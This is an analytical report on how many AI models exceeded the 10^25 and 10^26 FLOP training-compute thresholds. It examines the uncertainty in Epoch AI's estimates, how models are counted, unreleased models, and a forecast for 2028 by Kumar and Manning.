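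Post-training can cause the same error within a single model. The February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on GPQA Diamond, and the September version scored 58%. Epoch AI treats the two as one model, but on the slope above, the gain corresponds to about twelve times as much compute.

### Testing the method on known models

To test how accurate imputation was, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the reference set one at a time and imputed their compute as if it were unknown. In a harder test, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

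| Model left out | True compute (10^24 FLOP) | Imputed compute (10^24 FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 26 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (with its family) | 0.72 | 0.35 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (with its family) | 6.3 | 20 | 3.2 times too high |
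| Llama 3.1 405B (with its family) | 38 | 46 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is decent for a method that uses only test scores, but not accurate enough to place a model near the threshold. The two test models closest to the threshold from below, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were both wrongly placed above it. The imputed figure for Qwen2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would probably have been on the list if Alibaba had kept its size and training data secret. Both tests of Llama 3.1 405B correctly placed it above the threshold, but only a large error would have put it below.

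A simple illustration turns the average error into odds. Suppose that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that they are as likely to be too high as too low. An average error of a factor of 2.2 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.99 in the natural logarithm of compute. The chance that a model is really above 10^25 FLOP is the share of the bell curve that lies below ln(estimate ÷ 10^25) ÷ 0.99:

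| Imputed compute (FLOP) | Chance of being above 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 54% |
| 2.2 × 10^25 (as for GPT-4 Turbo) | 79% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 90% |

In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o (10th to 90th percentile), which implies a 90% chance that the model is above the 10^25 threshold. The formula gives a similar 91% for the model's imputed figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

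For the seven models that depend mainly on imputation, the chances of being above the threshold add up to 5.8, so about one of the seven is probably below it. The errors may not be independent, though, because all seven estimates use the same kind of curve and a similar reference set. If the reference models were less efficient than those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of the estimates would be too high at once.

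Two pieces of evidence suggest that the errors tend to make the count too high. Five of the seven tests gave a figure that was too high. There are also more models just below the threshold than just above it, so errors of equal size will move more models up across it than down. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data had fifteen notable models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and only four above 10^25.

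The largest known error was an underestimate. Epoch AI imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but its mid-2026 data has 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as much. OpenAI had trained an unusually large model whose scores were only modestly better than those of smaller ones. Imputation estimates how much compute an efficient developer would need to reach a given score, so it underestimates the compute of any model trained inefficiently. Both figures put GPT-4.5 above 10^25, but the imputed one wrongly put it below 10^26.

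### Models close to the threshold

The thirty-three models are bunched just above 10^25 FLOP, so errors of a factor of two could remove several from the count. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and nine are below 2 × 10^25. The list would lose six models if every estimate were 25% too high, and nine if every estimate were twice the true value.

The six models closest to the 10^25 FLOP threshold are Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, Metabrain, Pangu Ultra and GLM-4. Small differences in assumptions determine whether they count. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a report that training cost less than 20 million euros. At 1.9 euros per hour for an H100 chip and 30% utilisation, 20 million euros buys 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. If the true cost was 17 million, the same calculation gives 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. At that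 cost but with 40% utilisation, the estimate rises to about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it.

The estimate for Llama 3 70B is just as sensitive, but it falls below 10^25, although Meta published a great deal about the model. The parameter-and-token rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta also reported that training took 6.4 million chip-hours, from which Epoch AI calculated 9.8 × 10^24 by assuming 43% utilisation. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of the two, 7.9 × 10^24. If it had used only the hardware estimate and assumed 44% utilisation, it would have put Llama 3 70B above 10^25.

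The two methods sometimes agree more closely. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Epoch AI got 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the parameters and tokens, and 1.9 × 10^25 from the hardware, using the time Nvidia reported for each training step to work out the length of the run. Although Nemotron-4 is within a factor of two of the 10^25 threshold, there is little doubt that it is above it.

Of the six models closest to the threshold, Pangu Ultra is probably also above it, because Huawei disclosed enough for a high-precision estimate of its training compute. Each of the other five is only slightly more likely than not to be above the threshold, so two or three of them are probably below it.

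The three video models are also doubtful entries. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that training Sora Turbo, the version of Sora that OpenAI eventually released, took between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^25, so Sora is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. The case for including Veo 2 and Veo 3 relies on the same sort of comparison with a rival's videos.

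These rough odds suggest that about five of the thirty-three models are below the threshold: two or three of the closest models, one of those with imputed compute, and one or two of the video models. To offset them, about a quarter of the 22 borderline models would have to be above it. That seems plausible for a group that Epoch AI couldn't rule out, so thirty-three is still a reasonable central estimate.

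### What counts as one model

The total also depends on which releases count as separate models, so better measurements alone wouldn't settle it. Epoch AI usually counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, but its list has separate entries for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company's reasoning models were built on GPT-4o, or GPT-4o mini for the smaller ones, and that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. With GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that is between 3.8 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the additional training would pass 10^25 by itself only at the top of the range. If o1 and o3 do share GPT-4o as a base, applying the rule consistently reduces the total from 33 to 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also be removed from the count if Google built it on Gemini 2.0 Pro, but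 Google hasn't disclosed its base.

Counting every version a developer releases would instead raise the total by eleven, to at least 44. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data includes nineteen versions of eight of the listed models, with different release dates up to the end of June 2025. GPT-4o, for instance, has versions from May, August and November 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has versions from March, May and June 2025. This rule would also make the count depend on how often companies update their products.

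Distilled models could raise the count further. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, isn't among the thirty-three, but Epoch AI notes that it "implicitly includes training compute of 1.5 Pro". Counting that compute would put Flash above the threshold if Gemini 1.5 Pro is above it.

These differences are as large as those from uncertain estimates. Even with complete access to every developer's records, one person could count 31 models and another 44.

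### Unreleased and unannounced models

Llama 4 Behemoth is on the list because Meta announced it, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), but Meta has apparently never released it. A month after the announcement, Nusca (2025) reported that engineers had struggled to improve it substantially and that its expected release had slipped to the autumn or later. According to Lockwood's technical notes, *Llama 4*, Meta then abandoned the model because it performed poorly. The technology site Codersera still listed it as unreleased in April 2026, with no public timetable.

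Behemoth almost certainly passed 10^25 FLOP anyway. Lockwood gives 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens, which is the basis for the figure of 5.2 × 10^25. At that size, the model would reach 10^25 after 5.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the way through training. That would take about nine days on 32,000 chips running at the speed Meta achieved for Llama 3.1 405B. Behemoth therefore belongs in a count of all trained models, but not in one limited to models people can use. Leaving it out reduces the total to 32, or to 30 if o1 and o3 are also counted as one model with GPT-4o.

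Meta announced Behemoth before finishing it. Had the company waited, outsiders might never have heard of the model, and even a thorough search for large models would have missed it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus may be such a case. The Decoder notes that Anthropic never released it, and it isn't on Epoch AI's list. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, and Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took around 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a completed Claude 3.5 Opus would very probably have exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic finished training it.

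Epoch AI argues that the largest models of any period are likely to become public, while smaller ones may not. This is reasonable for successful models, since a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a model will want to sell it, but less convincing for failures. Meta held back Behemoth, the largest model in its family, because it was disappointing.

Spending figures show that developers could afford many such runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. At $2 per hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a twentieth of that budget would have paid for about eighteen of them. Epoch AI also found that the final training runs of released models used less than half of the research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly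 Zhipu).

Developers run experiments mostly to learn something before a large run, so they have good reason to keep each one small. OpenAI therefore did not necessarily have eighteen secret models above the threshold. A few abandoned or internal models at each of the largest companies seems more likely than dozens. Such models can only add to the total, whereas errors in imputed compute can change it in either direction.

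## 2025: the first models past 10^26 FLOP

On 17 February 2025, xAI launched Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed ten days later and very probably passed the threshold too. Up to six other models from 2025 might also have passed it, but the evidence for most of them is weak.

### Grok-3

Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI did not publish a total, but it disclosed enough about its hardware and schedule for outsiders to estimate one.

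The company trained the model on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus came online over the Labor Day weekend, at the start of September 2024. Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, notes that pre-training ended early in January 2025. The run therefore lasted at most about 120 days. If all the chips worked for that whole time at 45% utilisation, the total is:

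100,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.45 × 120 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

A utilisation of 45% is within the usual range for large runs, but assuming 120 days without a pause on a new cluster is optimistic. Using faster 8-bit arithmetic, a run at 35% utilisation could have reached the same total in 77 days.

xAI also compared Grok-3 with its previous model. When pre-training ended, Musk wrote that it had taken "10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch, xAI's researchers widened this to 10 to 15 times, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported. *Compute-intensive models*, a snapshot of Epoch AI's database, uses the upper end of that range, along with an estimate of 2.96 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2.

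Epoch AI derived its Grok-2 figure partly from what xAI had said about Grok-3, which weakens the comparison as a check. The other support for the figure is xAI's statement that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows each approach's estimate for Grok-3.

| Basis | Grok-3's training compute (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10 times GPT-4 (the least that Grok-2 could have used) | 2.1 |
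| 10 times Grok-2 | 3.0 |
| 15 times Grok-2 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 chips, 90 days, 30% utilisation | 2.3 |
| 100,000 chips, 90 days, 40% utilisation | 3.1 |
| 100,000 chips, 120 days, 45% utilisation | 4.6 |

Epoch AI's estimate matches the highest figure in the table, but 3 × 10^26 FLOP fits the public evidence about as well. Both are above 10^26, so the choice between them doesn't change the count. Half the chips, running at 30% utilisation for 120 days, would still have performed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI rates its estimate "confident", and even a third of it would be above 10^26.

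These calculations cover only pre-training. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI's announcement, described the model as still in training, so post-training added to the total. xAI had more chips for post-training because it had doubled Colossus to roughly 200,000, according to R&D World.

### GPT-4.5

Hardware evidence puts GPT-4.5's training compute well above the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI first inferred from the model's test scores. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data lists 3.8 × 10^26, which is well within that range.

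GPT-4.5 could still be below the threshold, but only if the cluster and the run were both at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges and utilisation was under about 33%. Poor utilisation is plausible because OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying that no single cluster had enough compute.

Tootoonchian also described the project as aiming for another tenfold jump. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and ten times GPT-4o's would be 3.8 × 10^26. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* likewise suggests a possible tenfold increase, but only on the basis of the phrase "with every new order of magnitude of compute" in OpenAI's announcement. GPT-4.5's price of $75 per million input tokens, fifteen times what Lockwood lists for GPT-4o, is also consistent with a very large model.

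Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP to be released, but GPT-4.5 may have been trained first. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, when xAI was just starting to use its Colossus cluster.

### How long a factor of ten took

Grok-3 came out 23 months after GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes:

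years = ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

Training compute takes about 20 months to grow tenfold at a rate of 4x per year, and about 17 months at 5x per year. The first model above 10^26 FLOP therefore seems to have come three to six months later than those rates imply.

This comparison is a bit misleading, though, because both models were well above their thresholds. GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the largest training run had to grow less than fivefold to reach 10^26. Growing at 4 to 5 times a year, it would have reached 10^26 in spring 2024, most of a year before it did. Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, which over 23 months is growth of 5 times a year, or 4 times a year with the lower figure of 3 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

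Dating models by the end of training gives a similar growth rate. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and GPT-4.5 in about September 2024. If GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, training compute grew 18-fold in those 25 months, or 4-fold per year.

The growth came in a jump, after a year of releases in which no compute estimate exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. A smooth trend line is therefore a poor way to predict the month when a model first passes a threshold, even if it gets the size of the largest run about right over two years.

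### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and did not disclose its training compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure it grades as speculative. It reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up successor, and that Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4. Opus 4 could therefore be on the scale of Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, which belong to the same generation.

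Epoch AI's best guess is that Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though this is not based on direct measurements of the model. The plausible range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26. The range alone would suggest about even odds that Opus 4 passed 10^26 FLOP, but the odds are probably slightly better because Epoch AI's best guess is above that threshold.

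### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it was still the largest known training run in a summary that Epoch AI published in 2026. The estimate starts from Grok-3 and adds an assumed increase. Epoch AI puts the training at 246 million H100-hours, worth about $490 million, and warns that xAI's statements are "often vague". At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million chip-hours give only 3.5 × 10^26. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take 57% utilisation, or some use of 8-bit arithmetic. Either total is well above 10^26.

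Some people have suggested that Grok 4 reached 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls that dubious. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would fall short of 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic even at 100% utilisation.

It is harder to decide whether Grok 4 counts as a new model. At the launch, xAI showed it with the same amount of pre-training compute as Grok-3. xAI had instead increased reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards the model for achieving set goals. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on it for Grok 4 as for Grok-3.

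If xAI built both models on one base, they count as one entry under Epoch AI's usual rule. Epoch AI's estimates for the two differ by about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the additional training wouldn't pass 10^26 FLOP by itself. But xAI hasn't confirmed that the models share a base, and two separate pre-training runs of equal size would have looked the same on a slide.

### GPT-5 and the turn to post-training

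GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed more than 10^27 FLOP.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could match the earlier performance with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

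OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Post-training at that size needs many slow experiments and a lot of carefully made data, and Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is inferred from costs and competitive pressure, since OpenAI didn't publish the compute for either model. The inference is persuasive, but GPT-4.5 is estimated at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 could have used much less and still passed 10^26. GPT-5 is more likely to be below the threshold. If its base model was the size of GPT-4o and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, OpenAI would have needed 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training to reach 10^26, which is 1.6 times the pre-training compute.

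GPT-5 was the clearest case of a model trained with less compute than its predecessor, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was an earlier one, with about a third of the estimated compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are too close to rank, given their margins of error. As of September 2025, Epoch AI thought that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest models weren't always the best. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

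A shortage of chips, the other common explanation for the pause, explains why nobody clearly reached 10^27 FLOP in 2025, but not why so few models passed 10^26. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. But a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 6% of OpenAI's estimated fleet. OpenAI could have trained several such models, and seems to have preferred to use the compute for other things.

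As a result, new flagship models kept adding to the total above 10^25 FLOP, but many of them stayed below 10^26. The definition of training compute also became more important. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of post-training is above 10^26 under the European Commission's guidelines, but below it if a regulator counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024.

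### Google's models

The largest gap in the evidence is for Google's models. Epoch AI placed Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 10^25 FLOP because they performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of chips, but it gave no figure for either. That reasoning is adequate for the 10^25 threshold but gives almost no information about whether either model passed 10^26, since Gemini 1.5 Pro would have needed six times as much training compute to reach it.

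Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, again without disclosing the compute. It certainly could have trained any of these models past 10^26 FLOP, because it designs its own chips and has very many of them. But OpenAI also had the capacity, and probably chose a smaller model for GPT-5. A Gemini model's price and test scores don't show whether it passed 10^26 either, for the same reason that estimates based on test scores were wrong for GPT-4.5. If anything, Gemini 3 Pro is the most likely of the three to have passed it, because it came last.

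### The total at the end of 2025

The table lists the candidates, including Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 without a compute figure. It counts Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro as one model, on the assumption that they share a base model. The odds in the last column are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) | Kind of figure | Above 10^26? |
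|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February | 4.6 | Calculated from hardware and xAI's statements | Almost certainly |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 1.2 to 5.6 | Calculated from estimated hardware and duration | Very probably |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | None | | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 1.5 (0.5 to 2) | Guessed from related models | Slightly better than even |
| Grok 4 | July | About 5 | Scaled up from Grok-3 | Almost certainly, but perhaps not a separate model |
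| GPT-5 | August | None; probably less than GPT-4.5 | | Probably not |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November | None | | Unknown, perhaps even odds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | None | | Unknown |

The evidence best supports a total of two to eight models, most plausibly three to five. The total is two if only Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 are accepted and Grok 4 is treated as a version of Grok-3. It is eight if every candidate is above the threshold and Grok 4 is a separate model. Both extremes are unlikely. Claude Opus 4 has roughly even odds of being above the threshold, Grok 4's inclusion depends on the counting rule, and perhaps one or two of the four models without compute figures are above the threshold.

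No other developer had an obvious candidate for a model above 10^26 FLOP. Meta's unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, was at about half that threshold, and the highest estimate for a Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was 3.6 × 10^25.

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP was not obviously growing more slowly than the number above 10^25 had over a similar period. Four models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2023, nine and a half months after GPT-4 became the first. The end of 2025 came ten and a half months after Grok-3, the first model above 10^26. Three developers had a model above 10^25 by the end of 2023, while only xAI and OpenAI had one that was clearly above 10^26 by the end of 2025.

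Unannounced models could add to the total. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $140 million at typical rental prices. That is under 2% of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2025, so the company could have afforded an unreleased one. But the run would have occupied tens of thousands of chips for months, when OpenAI's product teams were short of them.

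## April 2025: a forecast that divides total compute among models

In late April 2025, when Epoch AI had counted about thirty models above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning published a forecast of how many there would be by the end of 2028. Their median was 165, including 81 above 10^26 FLOP. They projected how much computing power AI would use in total, estimated how much of it would go into training, and divided that amount among models of different sizes.

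### The four assumptions

The method makes four assumptions:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1 times a year.
2. Developers use 40% of it, and later 30%, to train the models they release.
3. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. This is the largest model share.
4. If L is the training compute of the largest model, then all models up to size m together take the fraction (m ÷ L)^k of the year's training compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1.

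Kumar and Manning drew the largest model's share of compute at random from a range of values, so their method produces a spread of possible counts.

The growth rate of 4.1 is a weighted mix of 3.4 and 6.3, with most of the weight on 3.4. The lower figure comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips, measured by processing power, to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027, and the leading company's share to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.4, which is the growth rate for that one company, although Kumar and Manning apply it to AI compute in general.

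The mismatch makes little difference, because in Dean's projection the share of AI compute used by the companies that train the largest models grows at about the same rate. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI work at Google, at Meta and in China together go from about 23% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 to about 77% three years later, an increase of 1.5 times a year.

Growth of 6.3 times a year would be much harder to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on.

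Later data suggest that 4.1-fold annual growth is about right for a leading company but too high for the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times.

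The training shares of 40% and 30% have weaker support. They match Dean's table for a leading company, which allocates 40% of compute to training runs through 2026, 30% at the start of 2027 and 20% by the end of that year. Dean labels this part of the work a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The table also covers all training runs, including those that never lead to a release.

For released models alone, 40% is almost certainly too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion running its models for users in 2024, on top of the $5 billion for research and development, so final runs took about 7% of its total compute spending.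 Their share of FLOP would be higher, because final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, but that could hardly explain the whole gap between 7% and 40%.

### A formula for the count

A simplified version of the method, with k set to exactly 1, gives a short formula for the number of models above any threshold. Let C be the training compute of all models released in a year. With k = 1, models up to size m take C × m ÷ L of it, so models in a narrow band between m and m + dm take C × dm ÷ L. Each of them uses m, so the band contains (C ÷ L) × dm ÷ m models. Adding up the bands from a threshold T to the largest model gives:

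annual count above T ≈ (C ÷ L) × ln(L ÷ T) = (1 ÷ largest model share) × ln(L ÷ T)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula treats the number of models as continuous, so it can give fractions of a model.

The easiest way to understand it is to sort models into bands, each covering a factor of ten in size. With k = 1, models between 10% and 100% of the largest one take 90% of the compute, and models between 1% and 10% take 9%. The lower band has a tenth of the compute, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so both bands contain the same number of models. That number depends only on the largest model share. For the forecast, Kumar and Manning drew the share from a log-normal distribution with a median of about 16%, which is the midpoint of 5% and 50% on a logarithmic scale. A share of 16% gives:

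ln(10) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 14 models in each band

The exact value of k has little effect on the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run, which stays between 14 and 15 with k at 0.9 or 1.1. It has a much larger effect on the number within a factor of 1,000. There, the formula gives 43 models for k = 1, while the full expression gives 56 for k = 0.9 and 34 for k = 1.1.

The formula also explains why the forecast's cumulative count grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If the largest run grows by a factor of 4.1 each year and the threshold stays fixed, ln(L ÷ T) rises by ln(4.1), or 1.41, each year. With a share of 16%, the number of models added each year therefore rises by about nine, for example from 20 to 29 to 38. Growth is slower than exponential because this rise is a fixed number rather than a fixed percentage. In a version of their paper for a workshop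 at ICML, a machine learning conference, Kumar and Manning describe the count as growing "superlinearly, but subexponentially".

The largest training run grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, so it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. The annual number of models above 10^26 FLOP therefore matches the annual number above 10^25 FLOP from about 20 months earlier.

### The forecast

The table gives Kumar and Manning's cumulative medians, with their 90% intervals for 2028, alongside the results of the simplified formula.

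| End of year | Above 10^25, forecast | Above 10^25, formula | Above 10^26, forecast | Above 10^26, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 46 | 7 | 8 |
| 2026 | 77 | 77 | 24 | 24 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 162 | 81 (45–148) | 81 |

The starting value for total training compute is roughly 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the total for notable models from 2023. The four models above 10^25 FLOP account for about 1.0 × 10^26 of this by Epoch AI's estimates, and smaller notable models make up the rest. The calculation multiplies the total by 4.1 each year and takes a quarter off the results from 2027 on, because the training share falls from 40% to 30%. The largest model share is 16% throughout. The model counts start from Epoch AI's tally of 24 above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and from zero above 10^26.

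With these inputs, the formula comes within three models of every median in the table. The central forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the compute used in 2023, its growth rate and the largest model share. The input ranges mostly affect the width of the intervals.

The formula also gives the number of new models in each year:

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
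|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 22 | 8 |
| 2026 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 31 | 17 |
| 2027 | 4.4 × 10^27 | 38 | 24 |
| 2028 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 47 | 32 |

The forecast's largest run for 2025 is close to the estimates for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, which both came out before the forecast did. Its largest runs for later years are well below those in the AI 2027 scenario. Dean projected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP ending in February 2026 and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP ending in March 2027, about three and five times as large as the forecast's largest runs for those years.

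The difference comes partly from how the two forecasts divide compute. In Dean's projection, the leading company puts its training compute into one very large model after another, and in 2027 it mostly continues to post-train the model it already has. Kumar and Manning used Dean's growth rate but assumed that the industry would spread its training compute over many models. If training compute were as concentrated as AI 2027 projects, there would be fewer, larger models.

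### What the result depends on

Compute growth has a small effect on the count because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. The largest model's share of compute has a much larger effect. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time in the simplified formula. The share changes from 2025 on, and the growth rate changes from 2026 on.

| Change to the inputs | Above 10^25 by end of 2028 | Above 10^26 by end of 2028 |
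|---|---|---|
| None (4.1 times a year, 16% share) | 162 | 81 |
| Growth of 3 times a year | 150 | 69 |
| Largest model share of 10% | 226 | 110 |
| Largest model share of 25% | 120 | 59 |

If compute tripled each year, the world would use about 40% as much training compute in 2028 as in the central case, but the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would be only 7% lower. Extra compute mostly makes the largest models larger, and a model counts once no matter how far it exceeds the threshold.

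For the same reason, it doesn't matter much that 40% is too high for the share of compute that goes into released models. The simplified calculation starts from the compute of models that developers released in 2023, so the level of the training share cancels out and only changes in it affect the result. The drop from 40% to 30% removes about two models from each year's count. If Kumar and Manning had followed Dean's table down to 20%, each year's count would have fallen by another two or three.

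The largest model share affects the count in two opposite ways. A smaller share leaves more compute for other models, but it also makes the largest model smaller, so the compute is spread over models that are closer to the threshold or below it. When the threshold is near the largest model's compute, the two effects nearly cancel. For 2025, the formula can't give more than about eight models above 10^26 FLOP at any share, and a share of 16% gives close to that maximum. By 2028, the largest run is far above both thresholds, so a smaller share gives more models above them.

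By Epoch AI's estimates, Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounted for nearly 40% of the compute of notable models released in 2023. In 2024, the largest model's share was at most 12%, unless one of the models without an estimate (o1, Sora and Veo 2) was much larger than the rest. The fourteen models from 2024 with a numerical estimate above 10^25 FLOP add up to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest of them, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, each used 3.8 × 10^25.

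Both shares are within the range of 5% to 50%, but they are too far apart to show that 16% is the right central value. Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later, starting from the largest training run. In its median scenario, all models together use about five times the compute of the largest one, so the largest has a 20% share. With that share, eleven or twelve models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, instead of fourteen. A median of 16% therefore seems reasonable for an average over several years, though it could be badly wrong for any single year.

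### Counting from the largest run instead

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would exceed a relative threshold, one that rises with the largest training run so far. For a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

This number barely changes because the threshold is always L ÷ 10. The term ln(L ÷ T) in the formula is therefore always ln(10), and the size and growth rate of the largest run have no effect. The result depends mainly on the largest model share: it is 14 at a share of 16%, 46 at 5%, and fewer than 5 at 50%.

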